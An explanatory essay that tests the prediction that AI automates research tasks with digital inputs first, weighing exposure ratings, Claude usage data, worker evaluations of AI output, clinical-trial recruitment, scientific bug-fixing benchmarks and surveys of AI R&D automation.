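# Do already-digital inputs predict which research tasks AI automates first?

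## What the prediction says and what would count against it

AI systems are taking over different kinds of scientific research work at different speeds. One prediction is that AI will first automate tasks whose inputs are already computer files, such as code, proofs and experiment logs, and will later automate tasks that require someone to handle physical materials or talk to people. A research task is a piece of research work small enough to hand over on its own, such as writing an analysis script or interviewing a participant. A task is automated when AI completes it to the standard people would require of a person and no person redoes the work.

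The order in which AI automates research tasks matters especially for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much safety work consists of experiments on AI models, which an automated alignment researcher can do entirely on a computer. Such a researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments on making AI models behave as intended. Other safety work is conceptual research, whose results people judge mainly by thinking about them, because no experiment or proof settles the question. Conceptual research also starts and ends in files, so the prediction, taken at face value, implies that AI will automate it early too. Whether that is believable depends on exactly what the prediction claims.

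Fixing a bug in an analysis program is a clear example of work done in files. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 119 jobs collected from real scientific software. One concerns a statistical test in bedtools, a genomics program. The test needs counts from a whole database, but the faulty version stopped counting when the query file ran out. The repair starts from digital input, which is material that already exists as files a computer can read, and produces digital output, which is a result that is complete once it exists as a file.

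The review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes patient recruitment as identifying possible participants, screening them, enrolling them and obtaining their consent. Much of the screening uses medical records. But someone also has to reach the patient, explain the trial, ask about whatever the records leave out, and wait for a decision. This is data gathering, which means getting new information from the physical world or from people rather than working with information already on record. So the prediction is that AI will handle the bug from start to finish before it handles the recruiting.

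### Why digital form might matter

AI models learn from examples, and work done in files leaves a record that can supply them. A bug repair in a public code repository usually leaves the broken code, the corrected code and some of the discussion, and Xu and colleagues used such records to build their test. A recruiter's phone call leaves much less. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on notes from several recruitment settings, and the notes from patients' calls to the recruitment office of the US National Institutes of Health averaged 22 words.

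Some files are more useful than others, though. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the successes in chemistry and materials science relied on data in standard formats. In most of science, the same kind of knowledge is scattered across equations in articles and code in different programming languages.

Work in files also needs no sensor or robot. Musslick and colleagues note that automated laboratory equipment often costs millions of dollars and rarely transfers from one field to another. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the idea that machines find movement and perception harder than reasoning. This is weaker support because, according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has ever properly tested the idea. The cost of equipment is a reason for delay whether or not the paradox holds. But it does little to explain the recruiting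 case, where an AI system could send the letters and make the calls without a robot and would still have to wait for people to answer.

Failed attempts are also easier to undo when the work is digital. An agent can copy a repository, ruin the copy, delete it and start again, mainly using up compute, the processing power needed to train, run and experiment on AI models. A recruiter who has discouraged a patient from joining a study cannot undo the effect of that call.

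Finally, a program can often score the result without a person's opinion, as a proof checker or a test suite does. This is called automatic checking. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), an agent was building scientific software under a physicist's supervision, with tests that compared its output against reference values. When a test found a numerical discrepancy, the agent compared intermediate quantities with the reference data until it found where they diverged, and corrected the code there. In one case, a grid had linear spacing where it needed logarithmic spacing. The agent resolved 10 of 15 issues this way without human help.

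Digital tasks do not necessarily allow repeated attempts with little compute or automatic scoring, and a task can have one of these properties without the other. Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists them separately among the conditions for an AI system to practise a task: it must be able to start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt rewarded by an automated process. Training a large AI model is entirely digital and a program can score the result, but each attempt may take a great deal of compute. A model can draft a hundred essays interpreting a set of survey results with little compute, but no program can identify which interpretation is correct. Some physical tasks can also be scored automatically, since a laboratory balance can weigh the product of a reaction without human judgement.

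Even if AI automates file-based tasks first, the files may not be the reason. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* emphasizes ease of checking instead, and Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) lists the availability of training data and the expense of reward signals (the scores a model learns from) as separate inputs to a forecast.

### Exposure, observed use and automation

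Testing the prediction requires choosing how to rank tasks, and there are at least three options: exposure, observed use and automation. Exposure is an estimate of how much time AI could save on a task, whether or not anyone uses AI that way. Exposure studies usually rate the tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. Observed use is how often records show people using AI for a task. Automation is the outcome that the prediction is about.

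A task can rate high on exposure to AI but low on observed use. One widely used exposure rating gives its top score to authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never observed Claude doing this task in its usage data. The company agreed that a language model could speed the task up, and listed legal constraints, special software and the need for human verification among the factors that can limit use.

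Observed use also depends on who the users are. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations. These occupations account for about the same share of Claude usage but only 4% of US jobs. Programmers' tasks will therefore rank high partly because programmers are especially likely to use Claude. Anthropic also found that use varied by product, with coding and office work taking a larger share when businesses called Claude from their own software, and education and writing taking a larger share in the chat product.

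A task can be heavily delegated to AI without being automated. Anthropic classes a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, whether or not the result was good enough to keep. Patient screening shows that a task can also be exposed to AI, and done with its help, without being automated. In one of the experiments by Fang and colleagues, AI assistance cut the time clinicians spent deciding on nine possible trials from 130 seconds per patient to 58, not counting the time spent reading the patient's file. That is more than twice as fast, which meets the usual threshold for calling a task exposed, but the clinicians still made every decision.

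The standard "required of a person" is demanding. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index. An easier standard would count many more tasks as automated, but it would also make the result less clear. In its review of the forecasting literature, Epoch AI complains that many methods fail to distinguish full from partial automation, and that predictions that ignore the practicalities of deployment can be hard to falsify.

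### Three versions of the prediction

"Digital inputs predict early automation" can mean three things, some easier to refute than others. Let *A* stand for "AI automates the task by late 2026" and *D* for "the task has digital inputs".

On the strictest reading, digital inputs are necessary for early automation by AI, so P(*A* | not *D*) = 0. A single counterexample would refute this, but it would have to be a research task that begins with gathering new data, from materials or from people, and that AI already completes to a human standard. Musslick and colleagues mention automated weather stations and continuous glucose monitors, which gather data from the physical world unattended. These devices show that physical work can be automated early with the right instrument, but ordinary machinery of this kind is not a counterexample because it is not an AI system doing a researcher's task.

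Digital inputs might instead be sufficient for early automation, so that P(*A* | *D*) = 1. A single task with entirely digital inputs that AI still cannot do would refute this version, and existing results already count against it. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, produced a fully correct result on 47.9% of their tasks. They had screened out overly simple fixes, and newer models may well do better, so the figure is a poor guide to how AI performs on everyday bugs. It does show that having all the material in files did not guarantee success. A defender could reply that AI will automate the remaining tasks next year, but if the cutoff for "early" can always be postponed, no observation will ever count against the claim.

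The modest version of the prediction is that digital inputs make a task more likely to be automated: P(*A* | *D*) > P(*A* | not *D*). No single case can refute it. It would be undermined if, in a reasonably varied set of tasks chosen without regard to the outcome, AI had automated those with digital inputs no more often than the rest.

Even if the odds version survives, digital form may only be a marker for something else, such as whether a program can check the result. Comparing tasks that are otherwise alike would test this. If AI automates physical tasks as early as digital ones when a program can check both, then checkability, rather than digital form, explains the timing. "Is it in files?" would still be a handy rule of thumb, but it would mislead for tasks that are digital but that a program can't check, and for physical tasks that it can. Musslick and colleagues name four factors that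 decide how hard a scientific task is to automate: the availability and quality of its inputs, its computational complexity, the hardware it needs, and how subjective its goal is. They observe that automation so far has gone to tasks that are favourable on all four, which makes it difficult to credit any one of them.

Anyone can also make the prediction true by construction, by dividing tasks so finely that AI always turns out to have automated a digital part first. Recruitment for trials, for example, includes comparing medical records with entry criteria, a step that works from files. Task boundaries have to follow how researchers divide up their work, and they have to be set before anyone looks at what AI can do.

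### Six facts about a task

Six facts are enough to compare tasks from very different fields on these points: whether the input is digital, whether the output is digital, how far the work can be checked automatically, how much of the context the AI system can access, whether the task requires gathering new data, and how much of the task AI does in late 2026. Context means the files, conversations and unwritten knowledge that a task depends on.

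| | Fixing a bug in an analysis script | Recruiting patients for a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: code, data, error messages | Partly: records and trial lists, but not what patients want |
| Digital output | Yes: the corrected code | No: the result is a patient who has agreed to take part |
| Automatic checking | Partly: some wrong fixes pass the tests | Little: clinicians judge whether a trial suits a patient |
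| Accessible context | Mostly, though some of the science may be missing | Partly: some of it is in clinicians' heads |
| New data gathering | Usually none | Yes |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Many bugs unaided; about half of a hard set | Finds suitable trials from records; people do the rest |

Bugs can be only partly checked automatically. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.6% on the tests that Xu and colleagues let it see, but it passed every hidden test on fewer than half the tasks. A researcher relying on the visible tests would have accepted a lot of wrong science. The tests in *Physics Is All You Need?* compared the shapes of curves, and in two cases the physicist had to notice that the numbers had the wrong magnitude. At the far end of the range, 33 sessions of autonomous work failed, and diagnosing the problem required a physicist's judgement.

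The effect of context is harder to assess, because supplying more of it does not always help. Xu and colleagues ran 91 of their tasks with and without extra scientific background. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with the background and 33 without it, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 with it and 15 without it. The differences are small and may be noise. In recruiting, missing context can determine whether a patient qualifies for a trial. The system that Fang and colleagues tested excluded one patient from a trial for people with no earlier treatment, because the record showed chemotherapy. The clinicians knew that the patient had received the chemotherapy when doctors mistook a lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the tumour itself had gone effectively untreated.

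AI is already good at the part of clinical trial recruitment that involves reading records. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports a system that judged 13 eligibility criteria with 97.9% to 100% accuracy, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, calls recruitment and eligibility assessment the most mature use of AI in running trials, but adds that nobody has yet shown whether the gains carry over to routine work at trial sites.

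Fang and colleagues supply some of that evidence. For six months in 2026, their AI system ran alongside a cancer centre's usual review on 27 live cases. Clinicians settled on 54 trial recommendations, 37 of which had come from the AI system alone. The study did not track whether anyone contacted the patients, or whether they consented or enrolled, and no file exists for those steps until a person has given an answer.

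## Exposure ratings compared with what people use AI for

Exposure ratings cover almost every occupation in the United States and put office work and manual work on one scale. Their scoring rules build in an advantage for digital work, so before treating a rating as evidence for the prediction, it helps to know how much of it comes from those rules and how much from anything AI has done.

### How digital form entered the scores

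Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, set out eight criteria for judging whether a task suits machine learning:

1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
2. Large digital data sets of input-output pairs exist, or someone can create them.
3. The task gives clear feedback, with goals and metrics that people can define.
4. It needs no long chain of reasoning that depends on background knowledge or common sense.
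5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision.
6. Users can tolerate some errors.
7. The pattern to be learned does not change quickly.
8. The task needs no specialized dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

An input-output pair might be a patient's record together with the correct diagnosis. In 2017 the most successful systems typically learned a task from many such pairs, so a task without them was a poor candidate. This requirement differs from the prediction, which is about the material a task starts from rather than the examples a system learns from. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also accepted that people could create the data by recording an existing process, labelling examples by hand or building a simulation. A task that starts from paper forms could therefore meet the second criterion once someone had scanned and labelled enough of them. The eighth criterion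 is closer to the prediction, and they included it because robots were still clumsy in unstructured surroundings.

*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) applied a longer version of the list to 18,156 O*NET tasks in 964 occupations. Crowdworkers rated 2,069 work activities from 1 to 5 on 23 statements, and the researchers linked the ratings to the tasks. Work activities are broader descriptions that several occupations can share.

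Physical work lowered a task's score but didn't disqualify it. If all 23 statements carry equal weight, a drop from 5 to 1 on one statement lowers the score by only 0.17, about half the standard deviation across tasks. This may be why morticians and concierges were among the five highest-scoring occupations. Animal scientists had the second-lowest score and archaeologists the third-lowest.

### A rubric for language models

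Language models changed what a rating had to ask. A user can describe a new task in a prompt, so nobody needs to assemble thousands of solved examples of that task first. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, therefore asked how much time a worker could save with a model that reads and writes text. Their rubric has three main labels:

- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could cut the time for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality.
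- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could. In their analysis this label also includes tasks for which the model would need to handle images.
- **E0, no exposure:** neither would clearly halve the time.

An occupation's exposure depends on the share of its tasks with each label. Eloundou and colleagues reported three versions:

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2

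The middle version, β, counts a task that needs extra software as half exposed. Based on human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ.

This rubric makes digital form a condition on the task itself. It describes a model that takes text as input and produces text as output, with the necessary context fitting into 2,000 words. It tells raters to choose E0 when in doubt, and for any task that requires any use of the hands or any walking, precise measurements, close inspection of images or a high degree of human interaction.

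One of the rubric's worked examples is a research task, in which computer and information research scientists "apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology". The task requires no hands or measuring instruments, so it is not rated E0. The principles to be adapted can go into a prompt as text, and the model already has the theory from its training, so the label is E1. That label means a chatbot of early 2023 could halve the time needed to invent new computing technology, which is hard to believe. The explanation attached to the label shows that the material can be entered as text, but it gives very little evidence about whether the resulting ideas would be good.

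In an interview study, the same rubric lists writing the questions as an E1 activity, while conducting a long interview in person would get E0 under its rule on human interaction. This order matches the prediction, but it comes from the instructions to raters.

Eloundou and colleagues regressed occupations' exposure (β) on the importance of various skills, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Holding the other skills constant, going from the least to the most reliance on science was associated with a β lower by 0.23. For programming, β was higher by 0.62, and for writing by 0.47. Some of the negative result for science probably comes from the rubric rather than from language models being bad at science, because raters had to give E0 to anything involving precise measurement or the use of a hand, and scientists do a lot of both.

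The result also depends on holding the other skills constant. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, used simple correlations and a newer rubric with a lower threshold. They found that the importance of science had a mildly positive correlation with exposure (0.34), well below that of writing (0.76). Scientists also read and write a great deal, so the simple correlation for science partly reflects those skills.

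Ratings of individual scientific occupations are even less stable. Animal scientists were near the bottom in 2018, but they were among the five most exposed occupations when Eloundou's human raters scored them, with 67% of animal scientists' tasks rated E1. Both AI and the question being asked had changed in those five years, but the method of rating probably matters too. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators mostly labelled work activities without knowing which occupations the activities belonged to. Their example is "execute sales or other financial transactions", which casino cashiers do in person and online merchants do at a computer, so a rater who sees only the activity cannot tell which kind of work it describes.

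### Why a rating cannot test the prediction

The E0 rule makes this comparison circular. Raters who follow their instructions never call a task exposed if it requires someone's hands, so they will always call tasks done without hands exposed at least as often. Even if robots ran every laboratory in the country, the worst result the prediction could get from comparing the two kinds of task would be a tie.

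Eloundou and colleagues reported that their scores fell as an older measure of exposure to robots rose, which they attributed to the limited exposure of physical tasks. This is a reasonable description of the scores, but it isn't evidence that AI will automate digital tasks first, because the scores already assume that.

The assumption was reasonable for a rubric about chatbots, which can't do physical work. Eloundou and colleagues never claimed to be testing an order of automation. They defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, without distinguishing between helping workers and replacing them. Evidence for the assumption therefore has to come from studies of robots and of what AI systems actually complete.

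For work with people the circularity is only partial, because the rubric is less strict there. It classes informing anyone of anything, "via any written or spoken medium", as E1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports that, as a result, benchmark labels had counted phlebotomists explaining a blood test to patients, and firefighters reporting on a fire by radio, as directly exposed. A recalculation moved 535 such tasks from E1 to E0, along with 3,149 from E2, including lawyers presenting cases to juries. Anthropic's data showed no Claude use for any of these examples. The recalculated scores are still ratings, but the absence of use is independent of them and suggests that the original labels overstated the exposure of tasks done face to face.

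### Simulated workers and real users

What people use AI for can provide evidence that a scoring rule cannot, because users are free to ignore the rule. Wan and colleagues rated exposure with a simulation instead of the usual rubric, then compared the ratings with use.

Wan and colleagues have a language model play a worker being interviewed by a labour economist. The simulated worker invents a job title, an employer and a number of years' experience, then describes the task and breaks it into steps with a time for each. Next it sees a prompt that such a worker might send to a chatbot and a real model's response. It goes through the steps again and estimates how many minutes a chatbot that could produce such a response would save on each. Another model removes steps that belong to a different task. The researchers run this process three times per task and take the median saving.

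One simulated computer programmer listed eight steps for designing a program, totalling 290 minutes, and expected a chatbot to save 115 of those minutes, about 40%, before irrelevant steps were removed. TheSavings were expected to be 25 of the 45 minutes spent outlining the core algorithm, but only 10 of the 45 spent reviewing existing code and documentation. The share saved on the review was smaller than the share saved on a conversation with the product manager, even though the code was already in files. This is probably because a chatbot has access only to what someone pastes into it. An agent that can open the repository would probably save much more, so these estimates understate what AI could do for such work in late 2026.

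The extra detail lowered the ratings. In the simulation, 46.6% of occupations had estimated time savings above 25% for at least half of their tasks, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. For example, the estimated saving for taking restaurant reservations was 80–100% under the rubric, as though the whole job were digital. In the simulation, the host had to update a waiting list and telephone people when tables came free. A chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems could do little to help with either, so the estimate fell to 0–25%.

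Wan and colleagues then checked their ratings against Claude use. They counted a task as used if it made up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Of the 2,017 used tasks, 1,478 (73.3%) had a predicted time saving of at least 25%. But of the 7,159 tasks with that much predicted saving, 5,681 (79.4%) had little or no use.

These counts give a use rate of 20.6% for exposed tasks. Calculating the rate for unexposed tasks requires the total number of tasks in the comparison, which has to be estimated. The O*NET version Wan and colleagues used lists 18,796 tasks, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sorted Claude queries from August 2025 into 17,659 tasks. Either total gives a rate of about 5% for unexposed tasks.

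| Predicted time saving | Tasks with Claude use | Tasks with little or none | Use rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 25% | 1,478 | 5,681 | 20.6% |
| Under 25% | 539 | about 10,000 to 11,100 | about 5% |

People were roughly four times as likely to use Claude for a task rated as exposed in the simulation. This advantage would disappear only if the comparison contained fewer than about 9,800 tasks, so the exact total matters little to the direction of the result. This is better evidence than a rating alone because nothing in the method forced users to agree with the simulated workers.

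It is still weak evidence about automation, partly because of the threshold. If use were spread evenly over 18,796 tasks, each would receive about 0.0053% of the traffic, only twice the threshold. A task that few people perform could fall below it even if every one of them used Claude. Many research tasks are this rare. For example, far fewer people analyse data from a particular kind of telescope than write business emails. A low share of total traffic could therefore mean either that a task is rare or that AI does it badly.

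Use records are also still partly circular. Records of conversations with Claude include people drafting experimental protocols, but not a robot running the experiment under another system's control. Low use for manual tasks therefore reflects the kind of product Claude is as well as the state of automation. The records are more useful for comparing tasks that a text-based system could plausibly attempt.

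Digital form does not guarantee that AI can help with those tasks. Physical interaction was the most common reason the simulated workers gave for saving little time. Real-time monitoring, live interaction, privacy constraints and proprietary systems also came up often. Privacy constraints and proprietary systems can prevent AI from helping even when a task's inputs and outputs are files. For example, a researcher may have ten thousand patient records in a database but no permission to show them to an outside model, so the records are missing from the accessible context. A rubric based on what AI can do in principle puts this task in the same class as one whose files anyone may upload.

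Even a better exposure score predicts use poorly at a finer level. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares country-specific exposure scores with the mix of Claude use in 95 countries during April and May 2026. Within the same work activity, higher exposure went with a higher relative share of use, but the scores explained little of the variation. Most of the variation comes from something other than the content of the task, perhaps local regulation or who has a subscription.

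### Use in the sciences

In the first data on Claude use, a sample of a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic found relatively high use for tasks from both the natural and the social sciences. Use was low for jobs that require moving objects or maintaining relationships with people. By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting that science's share of use was growing.

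Software work still made up a far larger share of use. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 sample, computer and mathematical tasks made up about 35% of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of the traffic from businesses' own software. In 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in January 2025.

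This order, with code first, science somewhere behind it and manual work last, appears to match the prediction. But a conversation that Anthropic classifies under a scientific occupation may not come from a scientist. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that academic papers and theses were characteristic products of coursework, so students probably account for a good part of the apparent research use. Occupations and tasks also differ for managers, who were 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. This suggests that managers mostly use Claude for something other than managing.

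The ranking of occupations also changes over time. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) followed 22 occupational groups through five releases of Claude data. Between December 2024 and February 2026, nine of the 22 moved to a different fifth of the ranking. The physical content of these jobs cannot have changed much in fourteen months, so new products and new users more likely explain the moves. Testing the prediction on any single release would partly measure the effects of those products and users.

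Delegation differs between products too. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that, in August 2025, people delegated the work largely or entirely to Claude in about 40% of queries on the chat product and about 70% of those sent through other software. Businesses may choose easier tasks for that software. They also have a reason to connect it to the files it needs, so that nobody has to copy them into a conversation.

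### When workers judge the output

How well AI performs a task is closer to automation than how much people use AI for it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of judgements about performance in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation made 60,845 evaluations of AI responses. The responses came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and the evaluators did not know that AI had written them.

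Evaluators scored responses from 1 to 9, judging them as a manager would. A score of 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across all models, 60.0% of responses scored at least 7, but only 49.7% scored at least 8. The share that met "the standard required of a person" therefore depends on the threshold, since the phrase could reasonably mean either.

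Success at the lower threshold ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Life, physical and social science had the second-lowest rate, at 54.8%. Computer and mathematical work had a rate of 55.6%, compared with 68.4% for construction. This gap is due to how Mertens and colleagues chose the tasks, and doesn't mean that AI is better at building houses than at writing software.

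They started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 where a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long, and checked that a model could complete each example in text alone, with all the necessary information in the prompt. When an example failed the check, GPT-5 rewrote it, up to ten times. Evaluators then rejected examples they found unrealistic or unrepresentative of the original task. The results cover 6,648 of the tasks.

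One example began as the O*NET task of preparing restaurant checks. The prompt listed the dishes, the discounts, two tax rates and how five guests wanted to split the bill. One response charged $6 for each half of a plate of calamari that cost $6 in total after the discount, and another correctly charged $3. This is a fair test of arithmetic and reading, but the prompt already included what the guests ordered, which somebody in a restaurant has to go to the table to find out.

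The same thing must have happened to repair work. The models' 69.0% success rate is for written problems about maintenance, not physical repairs such as replacing a compressor. These problems may also be easier than the written part of a scientist's job. They were shorter, averaging 5.1 hours of human work compared with 16.3 for science, but length alone does not seem to explain the 14-point gap in success between repair and science. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in length lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points, so a roughly threefold difference would account for only about 3 of those points.

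Mertens and colleagues cannot show whether a task's form matters more than its field, because they deliberately studied only self-contained text tasks. AI succeeded about half to two-thirds of the time on such tasks from almost any job. The field made a moderate difference, of at most 19 points, and a job's usual physical setting did not prevent AI from giving good answers to written questions about it. They acknowledged that their design excluded work that depends on opening and editing files or on repeated exchanges with other people.

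In the study, the models did worse on text tasks from computer occupations than on those from construction, even though software developers work almost entirely in files. This is evidence against the simpler view that AI performs best in the most digital occupations. People still use Claude far more for software, possibly because a programmer can quickly check code by running it, which makes even an unreliable assistant useful. The study's evaluators could judge an answer only by reading it, and they might not notice that a confident analysis of an experiment was wrong.

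These success rates are also out of date. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues projected rates of 88–97% for most of their tasks by 2030 if the trend continued. They considered this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow. Even if the trend holds, the projection applies only to tasks that come with everything the model needs.

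A scientist's written task in this study and a task held up by privacy rules can therefore look identical on the two facts about digital form and differ in what the AI system is able to read:

| | Written task from a science job, as tested by Mertens and colleagues | Analysing confidential records with an outside chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: a short written problem | Yes: the records are in a database |
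| Digital output | Yes: a written answer | Yes: an analysis or report |
| Automatic checking | None used: experienced workers judged the answers | Partly: a program can check calculations, but not every interpretation |
| Accessible context | Complete: the prompt had to contain everything | Little: the chatbot may not see the records |
| New data gathering | None | None |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | 54.8% of answers usable unedited with models up to August 2025; newer models probably do better | Can write the analysis code, but a person has to run it on the records |

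Giving an approved model access to the database would remove the main obstacle in the right-hand column without changing the form of any file. Mertens and colleagues note that supplying such information in a real workplace can be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation. Tests that use actual work products, such as OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, or an organization's own research tasks, such as Epoch AI's trial, come closer to showing how AI performs under those conditions.

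## Code, training runs and experiment logs in AI research

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. They write code, use it to train and test models, and study the resulting files. AI is automating some of this work faster than the rest, so digital inputs alone don't determine what it automates first. This makes AI research a good place to look for what else matters.

### What researchers expected in 2024

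Owen (*Automation of AI R&D*, 2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over. Their forecasts differed. Two expected that within five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working code and finished experiments, which might cover half or more of their own work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

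All eight agreed about the order. They said that automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Owen sorted their tasks like this:

| Easier to automate | Unclear | Harder to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prototype code | Detailed planning of experiments | Choosing research directions |
| Debugging | Making code run efficiently at scale | Analysing results |
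| Monitoring training runs | Organizing training across many machines | |

Digital form can't explain why these tasks fall into different columns, because people do all of them at a computer. Interviewees said that bug fixes are easy to verify, so an unreliable assistant is still useful, and that monitoring is repetitive. They said that analysing results requires using earlier results to reason carefully about a new situation, and that mistakes have serious consequences. For training across many machines, they said that much of the necessary detail is missing from the data that models learn from.

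More than two years later, the order has mostly held, and the pace has been closer to what the optimists expected. Owen's shorter *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) describes asking researchers about two sample tasks, replacing one component of a language model with a more efficient version and fixing a timing bug in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight doubted that AI would do such work soon. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) was describing an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

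Agents don't always complete the tasks they are given. According to later OpenAI figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents' success rate without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

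Success rates vary greatly with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code runs a trained model once people are using it. These results do not clearly contradict the forecast that coding would be automated first, because Owen's interviewees had put monitoring among the easier tasks and were unsure about making code run efficiently at scale, which complex inference work probably involves.

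The gap also suggests that automatic checking is not a full explanation, because a task can have a good test and still be hard. A program can test whether inference code gives the right output and how quickly it runs, but the agents still failed at most of the hard cases.

The forecast may turn out to be least accurate for hypotheses. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized agents' research judgement. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

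### A finer list of tasks

"Coding" is plainly too broad a label if it covers both a throwaway script and an inference system. O\*NET is broader still. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories:

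- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering plans.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training, testing, hardware and services for users.
- **Analyze:** the results of experiments, the behaviour of models and other people's work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback and decisions.

Writing experiment code belongs under Build, and monitoring a training run under Run. Choosing what to run next belongs under Decide. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

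| Rating | What AI does |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

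Only a 5 clearly counts as automation. A 4 might count if the supervisor just reads and approves the result, but not if the supervisor has to repair it. Epoch AI's researchers made these ratings in June 2026 and call them "quite subjective".

The list is biased towards finding uneven progress because Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It also split tasks more finely where they called for research "taste". This is sensible for tracking what AI can do, but it means the percentage of tasks automated depends on how many parts Epoch AI split the difficult tasks into.

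OpenAI used the same categories to sort the output of its coding agents, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Long Yue (龙玥), in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that between January and August 2026, daily output per researcher grew by 198,200 tokens for research and infrastructure code and by 133,100 for launching, monitoring and debugging runs. Deciding what to do, and whether to continue or stop, still accounted for very little.

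Planning's small share of the tokens matches the order that the interviewees predicted, but it is poor evidence for it. Planning would have a tiny share even if agents made every decision in the company, because a decision to stop a training run fits into one sentence, while the code for the run may fill thousands of lines. Owen's interviewees likewise suggested that forming hypotheses took little time compared with testing them.

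Anthropic's measure of its own research has a similar weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

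The Rundown AI adds that this index weights tasks by the time people spend on them. If choosing experiments takes 2% of researchers' time, fully automating it would raise the index by at most two percentage points, even though a bad choice can waste all the work that follows. Another problem is that a model grades work done by the same family of models.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then measures how the models' success rate falls as the human time rises.

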